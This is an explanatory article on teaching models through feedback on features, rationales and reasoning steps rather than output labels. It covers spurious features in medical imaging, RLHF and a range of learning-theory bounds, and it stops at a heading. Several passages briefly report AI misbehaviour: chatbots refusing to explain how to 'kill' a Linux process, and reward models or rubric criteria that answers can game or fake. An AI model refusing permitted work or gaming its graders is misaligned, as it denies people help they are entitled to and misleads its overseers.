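# Supervising AI through feedback on features and reasons instead of outputs

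## What feedback on features and reasons is

Most machine-learning models learn from people's judgements about outputs. A person marks an email as spam, or picks the better of two chatbot answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs agree with those judgements. In feedback on features and reasons, the person instead says what should decide the answer, such as which words in the email matter or why one chatbot answer is better. The idea comes from work on sorting and searching text, and developers of language models now use versions of it when they grade steps of reasoning or write down principles. A model that learns to use the right reasons may need fewer examples and keep working when conditions change. But people are sometimes wrong about reasons, and such a mistake may do more harm than one wrong label on one email.

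### Output labels, feature labels and rationales

An output label is a person's judgement of the right answer for one example, or of which of two answers is better. A feature is any property of the input that a model could use, such as a word in an email or a patch of an image. A feature label is a person's statement that a feature should or should not influence the answer. In *InterActive Feature Selection*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones collected feature labels by showing volunteers one word or short phrase at a time and asking whether it was relevant to, for example, distinguishing baseball articles from hockey articles.

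A rationale is the evidence or explanation that an annotator gives for one output label, either as marked text or in words. *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a negative film review, where the annotator might mark "underwhelming" or "worst film since Johnny English". The paper calls these marks feature feedback as well. A feature label applies to every example, whereas a rationale applies only to the one being labelled, and it is not always clear how far it generalises. "Underwhelming" is evidence of a negative opinion in nearly any review. But the paper also covers natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where annotators had marked about 80% of the vocabulary as evidence at least once, against 21% for film reviews. In that task, a word can support "follows"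 in one pair of sentences and "contradicts" in the next, so few words are suitable for a feature label.

The table gives an example of each kind of feedback for three systems. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer.

| | Output label | Feature label | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email filter | This message is spam | The word "Tuesday" should not count | This message is spam because of the line "claim your prize" |
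| Two chatbot answers | Answer A is better | Length should not count | A is better because it gives the correct dose |
| Chain of thought | The final answer is wrong | The user's own guess should not influence the answer | The answer is wrong because the first step treats 1 as a prime |

### How models learn from judgements of outputs

An email filter is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A simple one has a numerical weight for each word, adds up the weights of the words in a message and converts the sum into a probability of spam. Training compares that probability with the output label and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. If a spam message contains the words "prize", "Tuesday" and "regards" once each, all three weights go up by the same amount, because the label doesn't indicate which word was responsible. The weight for "Tuesday" comes back down only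 after the filter has trained on enough legitimate messages containing the word. If a person marks "Tuesday" as irrelevant, the filter doesn't need those extra messages, which is why people expect feature labels to improve sample efficiency, the performance a learner gains per labelled example.

Chatbot answers seldom have one right label, so people compare them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual procedure. Developers first train a reward model on human judgements, so that it gives each answer a score r. The training assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

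P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores two points higher than B, the formula gives 0.88. The loss, which training reduces, is about 0.13 if the annotator preferred A and about 2.13 if the annotator preferred B, and training changes the scores much more in the second case. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

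One comparison gives very little information. Lambert notes that even where annotators used an eight-point scale, developers reduced it to a binary choice before training. Two answers can differ in length, tone, layout and accuracy, and a binary choice doesn't show which of these the annotator cared about. The model has to guess, and Lambert gives an example of what a bad guess can look like. In 2023, some chatbots refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program). Lambert partly blames deployment settings, so training was not solely at fault. Still, a feature label such as "the word 'kill' alone is no ground for refusal" describes the fault much more directly than a thumbs-down on one refusal.

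For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. The language model writes several solutions, the program gives 1 to the correct ones and 0 to the rest, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Lambert's example is the sum of the primes below 20, which is 77. A short script extracts the final number "regardless of how the model arrived at it", so a solution that counts 1 as a prime and then makes an addition error that lowers the total by 1 still earns full reward. Feedback on the final answer only is called outcome supervision. Process supervision gives feedback on the individual steps and would catch both errors. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), an early comparison found that process supervision reduced errors in the reasoning. However, *VeriGate* (2026) points out that the scores for steps usually come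 from another trained model, which can be biased or open to gaming, while checks on final answers are sparse but hard to cheat if the checker is sound.

### One thousand X-rays

In a hypothetical example, a research team has 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 with pneumonia and 500 without. Every pneumonia scan comes from a hospital that stamps its scans in the corner, and every healthy scan comes from a hospital that does not. The rules "a lung shadow means pneumonia" and "a stamp means pneumonia" both classify all 1,000 scans correctly. Another 10,000 correct output labels on scans with the same pattern would not distinguish between the two rules, but a radiologist could do so with one feature label saying that the stamp should not count.

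The stamp is a spurious feature, a property that occurs with the right answer in the training data but does not make it right. Relying on it becomes harmful under distribution shift, when the model is used on data that differs from its training data. At a third hospital that stamps everything, a model with the stamp rule would conclude that every patient has pneumonia.

Output labels fail in this example only because the two features always occur together in the data. A single stamped scan of a healthy patient would also be enough to tell them apart, but whoever collects the data may not know to look for one.

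Something close to this has happened with real hospital data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* describes neural networks trained on scans from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image, and its appearance reveals which hospital took the scan. The researchers scored the networks by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing). A rule that used only the hospital and ignored the image reached 0.861. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on their pooled scans, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within the National Institutes of Health, and 0.815 at a third hospital system in Indiana.

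The researchers then varied the link between hospital and pneumonia. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well outside as inside, scoring 0.732 against 0.739. When they made pneumonia 99 times as common at Mount Sinai, the score rose to 0.899 inside and fell to 0.641 outside. This is strong evidence that the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

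This example is also a reason not to take the single feature label too literally. An instruction to ignore the token would not have been enough, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of a scan were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The researchers noticed some of the clues, such as inverted colours in emergency-department scans, only when they looked through the images by hand. People can label only the features they have noticed, and there are many they could miss. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) mentions pen marks beside skin lesions and chest drains in patients with a collapsed lung.

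When people do know which misleading feature a model relies on, training the model to ignore it can work. Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a classifier to ignore whether an X-ray was taken from the front or the back. It made better predictions at outside hospitals than a standard model did.

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez deliberately trained a network on tiny images whose labels fit two rules equally well, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. The network learned the corner rule every time. They then marked the corners as irrelevant in some images. During training they computed attributions, which estimate how much each part of the input influenced the output, and penalised the network for large attributions in the marked areas. Fifty marked images,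 0.2% of the data, were enough to switch the network to the other rule, provided that every round of training included marked examples. A correction that a person could state in one sentence may therefore require dozens of marked images to change a network.

### When the feedback is wrong

Suppose the radiologist mistakenly declares the shadow irrelevant. The training procedure applies this mistake to all 1,000 images, pushing the model to rely on the stamp. Adding more images of the same kind does not correct the mistake.

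Label noise, meaning errors in the feedback, does less damage when it consists of scattered mistakes in output labels. Suppose an annotator gets 10% of the diagnoses wrong at random. About 450 of the 500 scans with a shadow are still labeled "pneumonia", compared with about 50 of the 500 without one. The difference between the groups shrinks from 100 percentage points to 80, but the scans with a shadow still have the higher rate of pneumonia labels. Random errors would practically never mislabel most of the shadowed scans, because that would take more than 250 errors among them when about 50 are expected.

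The errors cancel only partly, since a smaller gap takes more examples to detect. Some errors are also not random. An annotator who overlooks every faint shadow makes the same mistake each time, which has much the same effect as a wrong feature label. Lambert makes a related distinction between human feedback, which is "high-noise and low-bias", and feedback from AI models, which is low-noise and high-bias. Feature labels seem more like AI feedback in this respect, even when a human gives them, because they are very consistent, which is a problem if they are wrong.

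Ross and colleagues partly guarded against this by penalising the use of marked inputs instead of deleting them. They did so because even human marks may be imprecise, and with a penalty the output labels can still outweigh a bad mark. This would not help much in the X-ray case, because the stamp fits the output labels just as well as the shadow does.

### Instead of, in addition to, or at equal cost

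Whether feature feedback is "better" depends on the alternative, and studies often blur three comparisons.

A researcher can test feedback on features instead of outputs by giving one learner only feature labels and another only output labels. Comparing the two shows how useful each kind of feedback is on its own. Theorists sometimes measure this with a mistake bound, the largest number of wrong predictions a learning algorithm can make before it has learned the rule.

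More often, both learners get the same output labels and one also gets feature feedback. Katakkar and colleagues did this with 1,200 film reviews, with and without marked phrases. On further film reviews from the same collection, the marks did not help the language model ELECTRA (91.8% accuracy with them, 93.2% without). On Yelp reviews, which it had not trained on, the marks raised accuracy from 79.0% to 84.6%. They found no such benefit for natural language inference. The Yelp result is decent evidence that the marks contain information that the labels lack, but the annotators could have used the time they took to mark phrases to label more reviews instead.

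Only a comparison at equal human time answers that objection, and it can favour either feedback on outputs or feedback on features and reasons. Raghavan and colleagues found that their volunteers judged a word in about a fifth of the time they needed for a document, which favours feature labels, but a carefully written reason can easily take longer than a verdict. A method that needs half as many examples still takes more human time if each example takes three times as long.

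### Four things a person can give feedback on

The word "feature" also has several meanings. People can give feedback on input features, features of an answer, steps of reasoning, or the principles behind a decision, and evidence about one of these does not necessarily hold for the others.

Input features, such as the stamp, exist before the model runs, which makes them comparatively easy to test. A researcher can erase the stamp and see whether the diagnosis changes.

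A model produces the features of its own answers, so it can learn to fake them. Lambert describes rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another model uses to grade each answer. One criterion, for a request about a museum exhibit, requires exactly five artifacts from different cultures. That is hard to fake, but a criterion like "sounds well informed" would be much easier to meet with an answer that isn't well informed.

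A further problem with feedback on reasoning steps is that the answer may not depend on them. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's chain of thought short at every point and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. If the probability hardly changes, the answer depends little on the written reasoning. They trained a small language model on 40 tasks with rewards for correct answers only, and this dependence fell on 19 of them. Such rewards don't prevent the fall, because they are the same whether or not the answer came from the reasoning. They repaired much of this by rewarding the dependence directly, without losing accuracy. Feedback on the steps alone would not have guaranteed that the answer depended on them.

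Principles are the most general of the four. In Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method that Lambert describes, a language model criticises and revises its own answers using written questions such as "Is the answer truthful?" Such a principle covers cases that nobody thought to list. But the model has to interpret it each time, and a misreading is harder to detect than reliance on a stamp because there is no single thing to erase from the input.

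## Learning theory: how much a feature explanation is worth, and what a wrong one costs

In the X-ray example, one feature label settled a question that another 10,000 output labels would have left open. Learning theorists prove theorems about comparisons like this. They fix what a teacher may tell a learner, let an opponent choose the hardest examples, and derive a limit on how many mistakes the learner can make. Their results are exact, but they hold only for the idealised teachers the theorems describe.

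### Correcting a classifier with features

In 2018, Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, proposed a protocol in which a person corrects a classifier one example at a time. Each round goes as follows:

1. A new example arrives, say a seahorse.
2. The learner predicts a label and names an earlier example with that label as its grounds. It might predict "mammal" because of a horse it saw before.
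3. If the prediction is right, the teacher does nothing.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the right label (fish) and a feature that the new example has and the earlier one lacks (it lives in water).

Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the examples fall into m groups, or components, such as land mammals and bony fish. All members of a component share a label, and for any two components with different labels, some single feature separates them. The teacher only has to name a feature that separates the seahorse's component from the horse's, so "lives in water" works even though dolphins are mammals that live in water. Such a correction is narrower than a feature label but broader than a rationale, because it covers every pair of animals from the two components. The learner does not know what the components are.

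*Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) gives a simple algorithm for this protocol. The learner keeps a list of rules, each with a label and some conditions. If a new animal meets all the conditions of a rule, the learner predicts that rule's label. If no rule fits, it predicts the label of the first animal. When a rule gives a wrong answer, the learner adds the opposite of the teacher's feature to that rule as a new condition. When the default answer is wrong, it starts a new rule with the right label and no conditions. It deletes any rule that reaches m conditions.

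Here is a made-up run with four components: land mammals, aquatic mammals, fish and birds. The first animal is a horse, so the default answer is "mammal".

| New animal | Prediction | Teacher's correction | Rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout | Mammal, like the horse | Fish: lives in water | Fish, with no conditions |
| Cow | Fish, like the trout | Mammal: lives on land | Fish if it lives in water |
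| Dolphin | Fish, like the trout | Mammal: has no gills | Fish if it lives in water and has gills |
| Sparrow | Mammal, like the horse | Bird: has feathers | Same fish rule; bird, with no conditions |
| Cat | Bird, like the sparrow | Mammal: has no feathers | Same fish rule; bird if it has feathers |

After five mistakes, the learner classifies every animal from the four components correctly. The mistakes about the cow and the cat happen because a rule without conditions fits everything. The original algorithm of Dasgupta and colleagues uses the teacher's first feature as the new rule's first condition, so it would have made only three mistakes here. Sabato's version discards that feature, so a wrong one does no harm at that point.

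### Why unused features cost nothing

If the teacher never errs, Sabato's learner makes at most m(m−1) mistakes with m components, or 12 with four. Every mistake either starts a rule or adds one condition to a rule, so counting rules and conditions is enough. A rule always covers the whole component it started from, and the learner starts a new rule only for an animal that no rule covers, so no component gets two rules. The component behind the default answer gets none, which leaves at most m−1 rules. Each condition permanently excludes at least one other component from its rule, so a rule has at most m−1 conditions. Each rule therefore accounts for at most m mistakes, one to start it and up to m−1 to refine it, which gives m(m−1) in total.

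This argument holds however many features are available, even infinitely many, because the learner uses only those the teacher has named. Classic guarantees for learners that see only labels, such as those for the perceptron, depend on the number of features. Feature feedback also reduces the computation needed. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that "either this combination or that one" rules are computationally intractable to learn from labels in general, while their algorithm efficiently learns a large family of them, including every decision tree.

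The guarantee gets weak when there are many components. With a hundred, it allows 9,900 mistakes, and Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) proved in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* that no algorithm can improve on the order of m² mistakes in the worst case, where m is the number of components. Typical runs may make far fewer mistakes. Dasgupta and colleagues tried the original algorithm on a table of 101 animals with 21 yes-or-no features and seven classes. It made 14 mistakes and ended with eight rules and a default, even though the features were chosen at random from those that separated the two animals. That implies at least nine components, and for nine their bound of m² is 81. This was an illustration with no human teacher and no comparison with learning from labels alone, so it doesn't show how much the features helped.

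### One mistake or infinitely many

*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) uses an extreme case to show the most a feature can help a learner. Every example is an infinite string of 0s and 1s, and its label is the digit at the same position, n, in every string. The learner does not know n. It starts with two labelled examples, the string of all 0s (label 0) and the string of all 1s (label 1).

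With feature feedback, the learner needs only one mistake to learn the rule. It predicts 0 each time, giving the all-0s string as its reason, until it makes a mistake on a string whose label is 1. The teacher must then name a feature that this string has and the all-0s string lacks. In this problem, the teacher always names the feature that decides the label, "position n is 1". That feature is the rule, so the learner makes no more mistakes.

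With labels alone, an opponent can make the learner err in every round, forever. The opponent tracks the positions that fit all the labels so far, initially all of them. It presents a string that alternates between 0 and 1 on those positions, waits for the prediction and declares the other label correct. Suppose the first string is 0101… and the learner predicts 1. The opponent announces 0, which rules out the even positions and leaves 1, 3, 5 and so on. The next string has a 0 at positions 1, 5, 9… and a 1 at positions 3, 7, 11…. Whatever the learner predicts, infinitely many positions remain, so after any number of rounds some valid rule still agrees with every label the opponent has announced.

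The gap between one mistake and infinitely many depends largely on the string being infinite. If the string has N positions, a learner with only labels can follow the majority of the positions still consistent with those labels, so each mistake rules out at least half of them. The learner then makes at most about log₂ N mistakes, which is 10 for 1,024 positions and 20 for about a million. Avoiding 19 of 20 mistakes is still a large improvement, but much smaller than the theorem suggests. The teacher's feature is also the complete answer here, which makes it as informative as a reason can be.

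At the other extreme, a reason can add nothing to the label. Bar Oz and colleagues show how to turn any label-only problem into a feature-feedback problem in which the teacher's feature amounts to "it is this very example", which leaves the best possible mistake bound unchanged. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) finds a similar range for feedback in words. A learner that gets only a reward may have to try every possible sequence, while one that is shown its first mistake and how to correct it needs far fewer attempts. Random text gives no guarantee. The value of an explanation therefore depends on how many wrong rules it eliminates that the label alone would not.

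### What wrong corrections cost

Teachers make mistakes, and some animals don't fit simple rules. Dasgupta and Sabato count a round as an exception if the label or the feature doesn't fit the teacher's own components. The learner can catch some errors by checking the two animals. If the teacher says that the cow differs from the trout because the cow has gills, the learner can see that this is false and ignore the feature. The harmful features do distinguish the two animals but don't separate the components they belong to.

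Suppose the teacher says that the cow differs from the trout because it is more than a metre long. This is true, but the fish rule now covers only fish up to a metre long. No rule fits a shark, so the learner wrongly calls it a mammal and then has to start a second fish rule. It has to learn about water and gills separately for each rule, from an elk and a dolphin for the shark's and from a mouse and a platypus for the trout's. Counting the sparrow and the cat, the learner makes nine mistakes instead of five.

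Dasgupta and Sabato show that treating such errors as correct and adding components to accommodate them makes the guarantee depend on the number of features after all. In a world with a single component, p yes-or-no features and one exception, the exception can have p neighbours, each differing from it in a different feature. No feature separates two of these neighbours from the exception, so each neighbour needs its own component, and the number of components rises from one to p+1.

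Sabato's algorithm deletes rules instead. A sound rule never needs m conditions, so a rule that reaches m either contains an error or resulted from one. With k exceptions, Sabato's theorem bounds the number of mistakes by m(m−1) + mk, whereas the bound for the earlier algorithm of Dasgupta and Sabato was of the order of m²k + mk². But Sabato's proof omits the mistake that starts each rule, so the formula can be too low by up to k. With one component and one exception, it gives a bound of one mistake, but a wrongly labelled example causes one mistake and starts a rule without conditions, which causes a second mistake on the next example. Allowing m+1 mistakes per exception instead of m corrects the bound.

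For ten components, Sabato's formula gives 90 mistakes with no exceptions, 140 with five exceptions and 1,090 with 100. The repair adds at most 5 mistakes to the second figure and 100 to the third. In the worst case, each wrong correction therefore adds roughly as many mistakes as there are components.

Each exception adds fewer mistakes to the bound if every component has its own label. For this case, Sabato gives a randomised algorithm that makes at most 2m(m−1) + 6k mistakes on average. With ten components, this is the better guarantee once there are at least 23 exceptions. If the fish rule excludes an example labelled "fish", the learner knows which rule is wrong and can remove one bad condition from it. If several components share the label "fish", the learner can't tell whether to repair an old rule or start a new one.

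### The worst case for any learner

Bar Oz and colleagues ask the same question about feature feedback in general, without assuming components. They give each problem a dimension d, the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee if the teacher never errs. The problem with the infinite strings has d = 1. With k faulty rounds, a crude method guarantees at most (k+1)d + k mistakes. The learner runs the best algorithm for a perfect teacher. If that algorithm makes d+1 mistakes, at least one round must have been faulty, so the learner restarts it from scratch. This can happen at most k times, after d+1 mistakes each time, and the last run adds at most d.

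For some problems, no learner can do much better than one that forgets everything. Bar Oz and colleagues construct problems in which no learner can guarantee fewer than (k+1)d − k − 2 mistakes. For label-only problems of dimension d, the best guarantee is k plus a term of order √(kd) + d. The table compares the two for d = 10. The label-only figures are rough because the unknown constant is set to 1.

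| Faulty rounds (k) | Hardest feature-feedback problems | Label-only problems |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53 to 65 mistakes | about 22 |
| 100 | 908 to 1,110 | about 142 |
| 1,000 | 9,008 to 11,010 | about 1,110 |

The table's columns compare different problems that have the same d, not two ways of teaching one task, so the table doesn't show that labels are the safer choice. Taking the features away from a task can raise its d enormously, as it did for the infinite strings. A learner can also ignore the features and rely on the labels, so wrong features need not leave it worse off than labels alone would. For the hard problems in the proof, labels alone give no finite guarantee.

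The difference between the columns matters most in long runs. Theorists subtract the k faulty rounds from the number of mistakes and ask whether the excess, as a share of all rounds, shrinks towards zero. Suppose that d is 10 and 1% of rounds are faulty. For label-only problems, the excess is about 0.4% after 10,000 rounds and 0.03% after a million. For the hardest feature-feedback problems, it is at least 8% in both cases, and no algorithm can make it shrink to zero.

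The proof uses secret sharing, a technique from cryptography. A secret number can be encoded as the height of a straight line at zero. Two points on the line reveal the number, but a single point is compatible with every possible number. More complicated curves extend this to any d, so that it takes d pieces to reveal the secret and d−1 pieces give no information about it. In the hard problems, each of the teacher's features contains one piece of the true rule, and the pieces fit together only if the learner cited the same earlier example each time. The opponent uses a faulty round to give some example the wrong label. When the learner later cites that example, the features it receives are pieces of a fake secret. The learner can't discover this before it has made d mistakes, and the opponent can do this again with every faulty round. In label-only learning, each correct label is weak evidence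 against the wrong rules, so the correct labels can gradually outweigh the faulty ones.

People do not explain things in scrambled pieces, so this result poorly predicts how many extra mistakes an ordinary teacher's slips would cause. It does rule out a good guarantee that covers every feature-feedback problem, but many problems are easier. If the features carry no information, the label-only guarantee applies and there are no extra mistakes. The component model may lie in between. Its dimension is about m², and Sabato's bound allows about m mistakes per exception, or the square root of the dimension, but nobody has proved that this many are necessary. Bar Oz and colleagues leave open which property of a problem determines how many extra mistakes a fault causes.

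The error guarantee also improves if the examples arrive at random rather than from an opponent who picks them. With ten components and exceptions in 1% of rounds, the bound for Sabato's rule list still allows mistakes in 10% of rounds, however long the run. But Sabato proves that another method can bring the error rate arbitrarily close to 1%. It first uses the teacher's corrections only to collect candidate features, then picks the rule over those features that best fits a fresh batch of output labels. A wrong feature among the candidates does little damage, because the chosen rule can leave it out. The method needs too much computation to be practical as it stands, but using features to narrow the search and labels to choose the rule seems a sensible way to limit the damage from bad reasons.

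### Random errors in output labels

For output labels, the standard result is much more forgiving. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, assume that each label is wrong with the same probability r, below one half, and independently of the others. Take a candidate rule that is really wrong on a share e of examples. It disagrees with the given label either because the rule is wrong and the label right, or because the rule is right and the label wrong. The share of disagreements is therefore

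e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r = r + (1 − 2r)e.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) emphasises that this noise never changes the order of the rules. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of the labels on average, and a rule with a true error of 10% disagrees with 26%. The better rule is still ahead, but by 6 percentage points instead of 10.

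The number of examples needed to detect a lead grows with one over the square of the lead, and noise multiplies the lead by 1−2r. The learner therefore needs about 1/(1−2r)² times as many examples:

| Share of wrong labels | Examples needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |

The factor reaches 100 at a 45% error rate, and at 50% the labels contain no information. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives the same factor for a crowd of annotators with a given average error rate. The factor is unavoidable in general, since *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a matching lower bound, even for learners with quantum computers.

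A learner with about 2,800 labels, 20% of them randomly wrong, can thus expect to learn roughly what 1,000 clean labels would have taught. Under the bound for Sabato's rule list, extra data cannot make up for errors in this way. With ten components, the bound allows a mistake in every round once a tenth of the rounds are faulty, at which point it guarantees nothing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to features, because that bound lets an opponent choose where the faults occur, whereas Angluin and Laird assume they occur at random.

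Errors in output labels can be just as damaging if they are concentrated. Diochnos presents a theorem about an opponent who may replace a share of the examples, including their labels. A learner that wants its error below ε can tolerate this only if the share is less than ε/(1+ε), which is 9.1% for a target of 10% and about 1% for a target of 1%. The opponent picks one rare kind of example and adds wrongly labelled copies until both labels are equally common for it. The learner then can't tell which label is right, however much data it has. The annotator who misses every faint shadow can cause the same problem by accident. Whether errors are scattered or concentrated therefore matters more than whether they are in labels or in reasons.

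### Marked words

If scattered errors in labels are harmless, scattered errors in reasons should be too, provided the learner collects many reasons before relying on any of them. Poulis and Dasgupta (2017), in *Learning with feature feedback*, prove a result of this kind. In their model, a person reads a document, labels it and marks a few telling words. Someone who marks "filibuster" in a politics article probably means more than that one rare word, so the algorithm treats the mark as pointing to a topic, a cluster of words that occur together. Each document is a mixture of topics. Some topics are predictive, meaning that they go with a particular label, and the learner has to find these topics and their labels.

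With labels alone, even finding an assignment that could have produced the data is NP-complete, so the computing time of every known method explodes in the worst case. With marked words, counting is enough. Each mark is a vote that links its topics to the document's label, and a topic receives a label once it has enough votes and a large enough share of them agree. If all predictive topics are equally common, the number of documents needed is of the order of P × ln(TK), for P predictive topics, T topics overall and K labels. With two labels and 20 predictive topics, this expression is about 150 for 1,000 topics overall and about 290 for a million, so, as with the rule list, irrelevant features add little to the number of documents needed.

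The theorem allows for occasional wrong marks but not for systematically misleading ones. For a predictive topic, its assumptions make the right label at least four times as common among the topic's votes as any particular wrong label, so occasional mistakes are outvoted. If annotators consistently took the hospital's stamp for evidence of pneumonia, the vote would link the stamp to pneumonia.

Poulis and Dasgupta also study linear classifiers, such as the simple email filter. Training normally penalizes large weights equally on all features. Poulis and Dasgupta weaken this penalty for the marked features and prove a tighter upper bound on the error. In the bound's main term, the squared size of the irrelevant part of the input is divided by c, a number above 1 that sets how strongly the method favours the marked features.

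Suppose a document has 10 relevant words and 990 irrelevant ones, each occurring once, and c is 100. The total under the square root falls from 1,000 to about 20. Because this term shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, it reaches the same value with a fiftieth of the data. But this improves only an upper bound on the error, and the true error without marks may already have been far below its bound. The calculation also assumes that the marked words are exactly the ones the best classifier uses.

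One list of relevant words for all documents amounts to a set of feature labels, but rationales differ from example to example. A bird-watcher may recognise one bird by its long bill and another by its red crown. *Few-Shot Learning with Per-Sample Rich Supervision* (Visotsky, Atzmon and Chechik, 2019) extends the theorem to rationales. It shows that the effective number of features falls from all the features in the data to the few that matter in each example, even if those few change from one example to the next. This is encouraging for rationales, since each one covers only a single example. Neither theorem about linear classifiers quantifies the harm from a wrong mark.

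### What the bounds leave out

In all of these models, a teacher who gives features also gives labels. Even the learner that finds position n after one mistake gets the correct label along with the feature. The theorems therefore show what features can add to labels, but not that a person should give features instead.

The bounds for feature corrections also count mistakes, which are a poor measure of human effort. The learner in the animal experiment made only 14 mistakes, but a real teacher would also have had to check the predictions it got right. Each correction also takes some thought, because the teacher has to compare two examples and find a difference that holds for their whole groups. It is easy to choose a difference that doesn't, as with the cow's length. Poulis and Dasgupta suggest that people can often mark features at "essentially no extra cost", but only timed studies can check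 this assumption and measure how often people choose the wrong features.

Finally, the theorems assume that the learner can tell whether any example has the feature the teacher names. In a table of animals, "has gills" can be a column, but a neural network that receives only pixels has no such column, so someone has to translate the word into a form that training can use. Ross and colleagues needed fifty marked images to make the correction about the corners, which would have counted as a single correction in the idealised protocol.

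## Learning theory: when seeing the reasoning steps helps

Many reasons are chains of steps, not single features like "has gills". Suppose a pupil has to add up the primes below 20. In demonstrated reasoning, the teacher writes out a correct solution and the pupil imitates it. In graded reasoning, which is what "process supervision" usually means, the pupil writes the solution and the teacher marks each line right or wrong.

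A demonstrated line shows the learner one correct line out of the thousands it could have written, whereas a mark gives it at most one bit of information. The theorems also use different baselines. Those about demonstrations compare the learner with one that sees only questions and answers, while those about grading compare it with one that reads the same full solutions but learns only how good each was overall. Demonstrations therefore have much more room to improve on their baseline.

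### What a demonstrated chain is worth

*CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) analyses learning from demonstrated reasoning. In its model, an unknown rule turns each question into a chain of steps and an answer. The learner has a set of candidate rules and receives random questions with the true steps and answers. It picks any candidate that reproduces all the steps and answers. The test counts only wrong answers, so the learner isn't penalised for reaching the right answer through different steps.

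Suppose a learner may answer at most a fraction ε of questions incorrectly. If the learner sees only answers, a candidate with an error rate just above ε answers a random example correctly with probability close to 1 − ε, so ruling it out takes about 1/ε examples. If the learner also sees the reasoning steps, it can also reject a candidate on questions where the candidate's answer is right but its steps are wrong.

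The chain-of-thought information measures how easily the examples expose bad rules. It considers every candidate whose answers are wrong on more than a share ε of questions, and takes the one that is hardest to tell from the true rule:

I(ε) = the minimum, over these candidates, of −ln P(same steps and same answer as the true rule),

where P is the probability on a random question. If the hardest candidate matches the true rule on 80% of questions, I(ε) is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22.

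A bad candidate survives m examples with probability at most e^(−m·I(ε)). With N candidates, the chance that any bad one survives is at most N times this. Setting that chance equal to a tolerated failure probability δ gives

m = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε).

The corresponding formula for answers alone has ε in place of I(ε). For infinite sets of rules, a measure d of their complexity replaces ln N, and seeing the reasoning steps reduces the number of examples needed from roughly d/ε to d/I(ε), ignoring logarithmic factors.

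A wrong answer counts as a mismatch, so I(ε) is never smaller than ε. Correct steps therefore cannot make this guarantee worse, as long as the true rule is among the candidates. Altabaa and colleagues also prove that with fewer than ln(1/δ)/I(ε) examples, there is a chance of at least δ that some bad rule fits everything the learner has seen.

### A lock with two kinds of log

In a made-up example, a lock has a secret four-digit code. Each question is a random code, and the answer is whether it opens the lock. There are 10,000 candidates for the secret code. Each wrong candidate gives the wrong answer for exactly two codes, its own and the true one, so its answers differ from the correct ones on only 0.02% of questions.

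Suppose the lock keeps a log showing which of the four digits matched. The hardest candidates to rule out differ from the true code in one digit, such as 4712 when the code is 4711. The logs for these two codes differ whenever the last digit tried is a 1 or a 2, which happens 20% of the time, so the information is 0.22. By the formula, finding the code with 95% confidence takes 55 examples with the log and about 61,000 without it. A direct calculation gives about 30 and 30,000, so the formula overestimates both numbers but gets their ratio roughly right.

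Suppose the log only repeats the digits that somebody entered. Every candidate produces the same log, so the information drops to about 0.0002 and the formula gives 61,000 examples again. Each line of this log is true, and it could be as long as the useful one, but a log helps only if a wrong rule would have produced different steps.

Altabaa and colleagues describe an even more favourable case, in which every chain identifies the whole rule. The information is then infinite, so one example is enough. If a chain contains the answers to T independent questions, it is worth about T ordinary examples.

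### How large the gains were in simulations

The largest gains came from simulations with finite automata, simple machines that read a string one letter at a time. Each letter moves the machine from one internal state to another, and the machine accepts the string if it finishes in a particular state. The answer was "accept" or "reject", and the demonstrated steps were the states the machine visited. Altabaa and colleagues picked a target machine at random and trained on random strings, repeating each experiment 500 times. For strings of ten letters, the learner with steps needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer examples. They had predicted about 600 times fewer from their formula.

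Longer strings increased the predicted gain, because a longer run reveals more of the machine's transitions. A complete run wasn't always necessary, since the early states carried most of the information. But the simulated steps contained no errors, and the learner could compare the data with every possible machine, which is impossible for a large neural network.

A second simulation gave a much smaller gain. The rule generated 16 binary digits, each determined by a weighted sum of the previous eight, and the last digit was the answer. The formula predicted a sixfold gain, and the learner that saw the steps needed about a fifth as many examples as the one that saw only answers. Even the wrong rule that was hardest to detect from answers gave a wrong answer on about 5% of inputs, so answers alone were already quite informative. If a demonstration took ten times as long to write as an answer,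 using demonstrations would save a lot of time on the automata but take longer than using answers here.

### Longer chains

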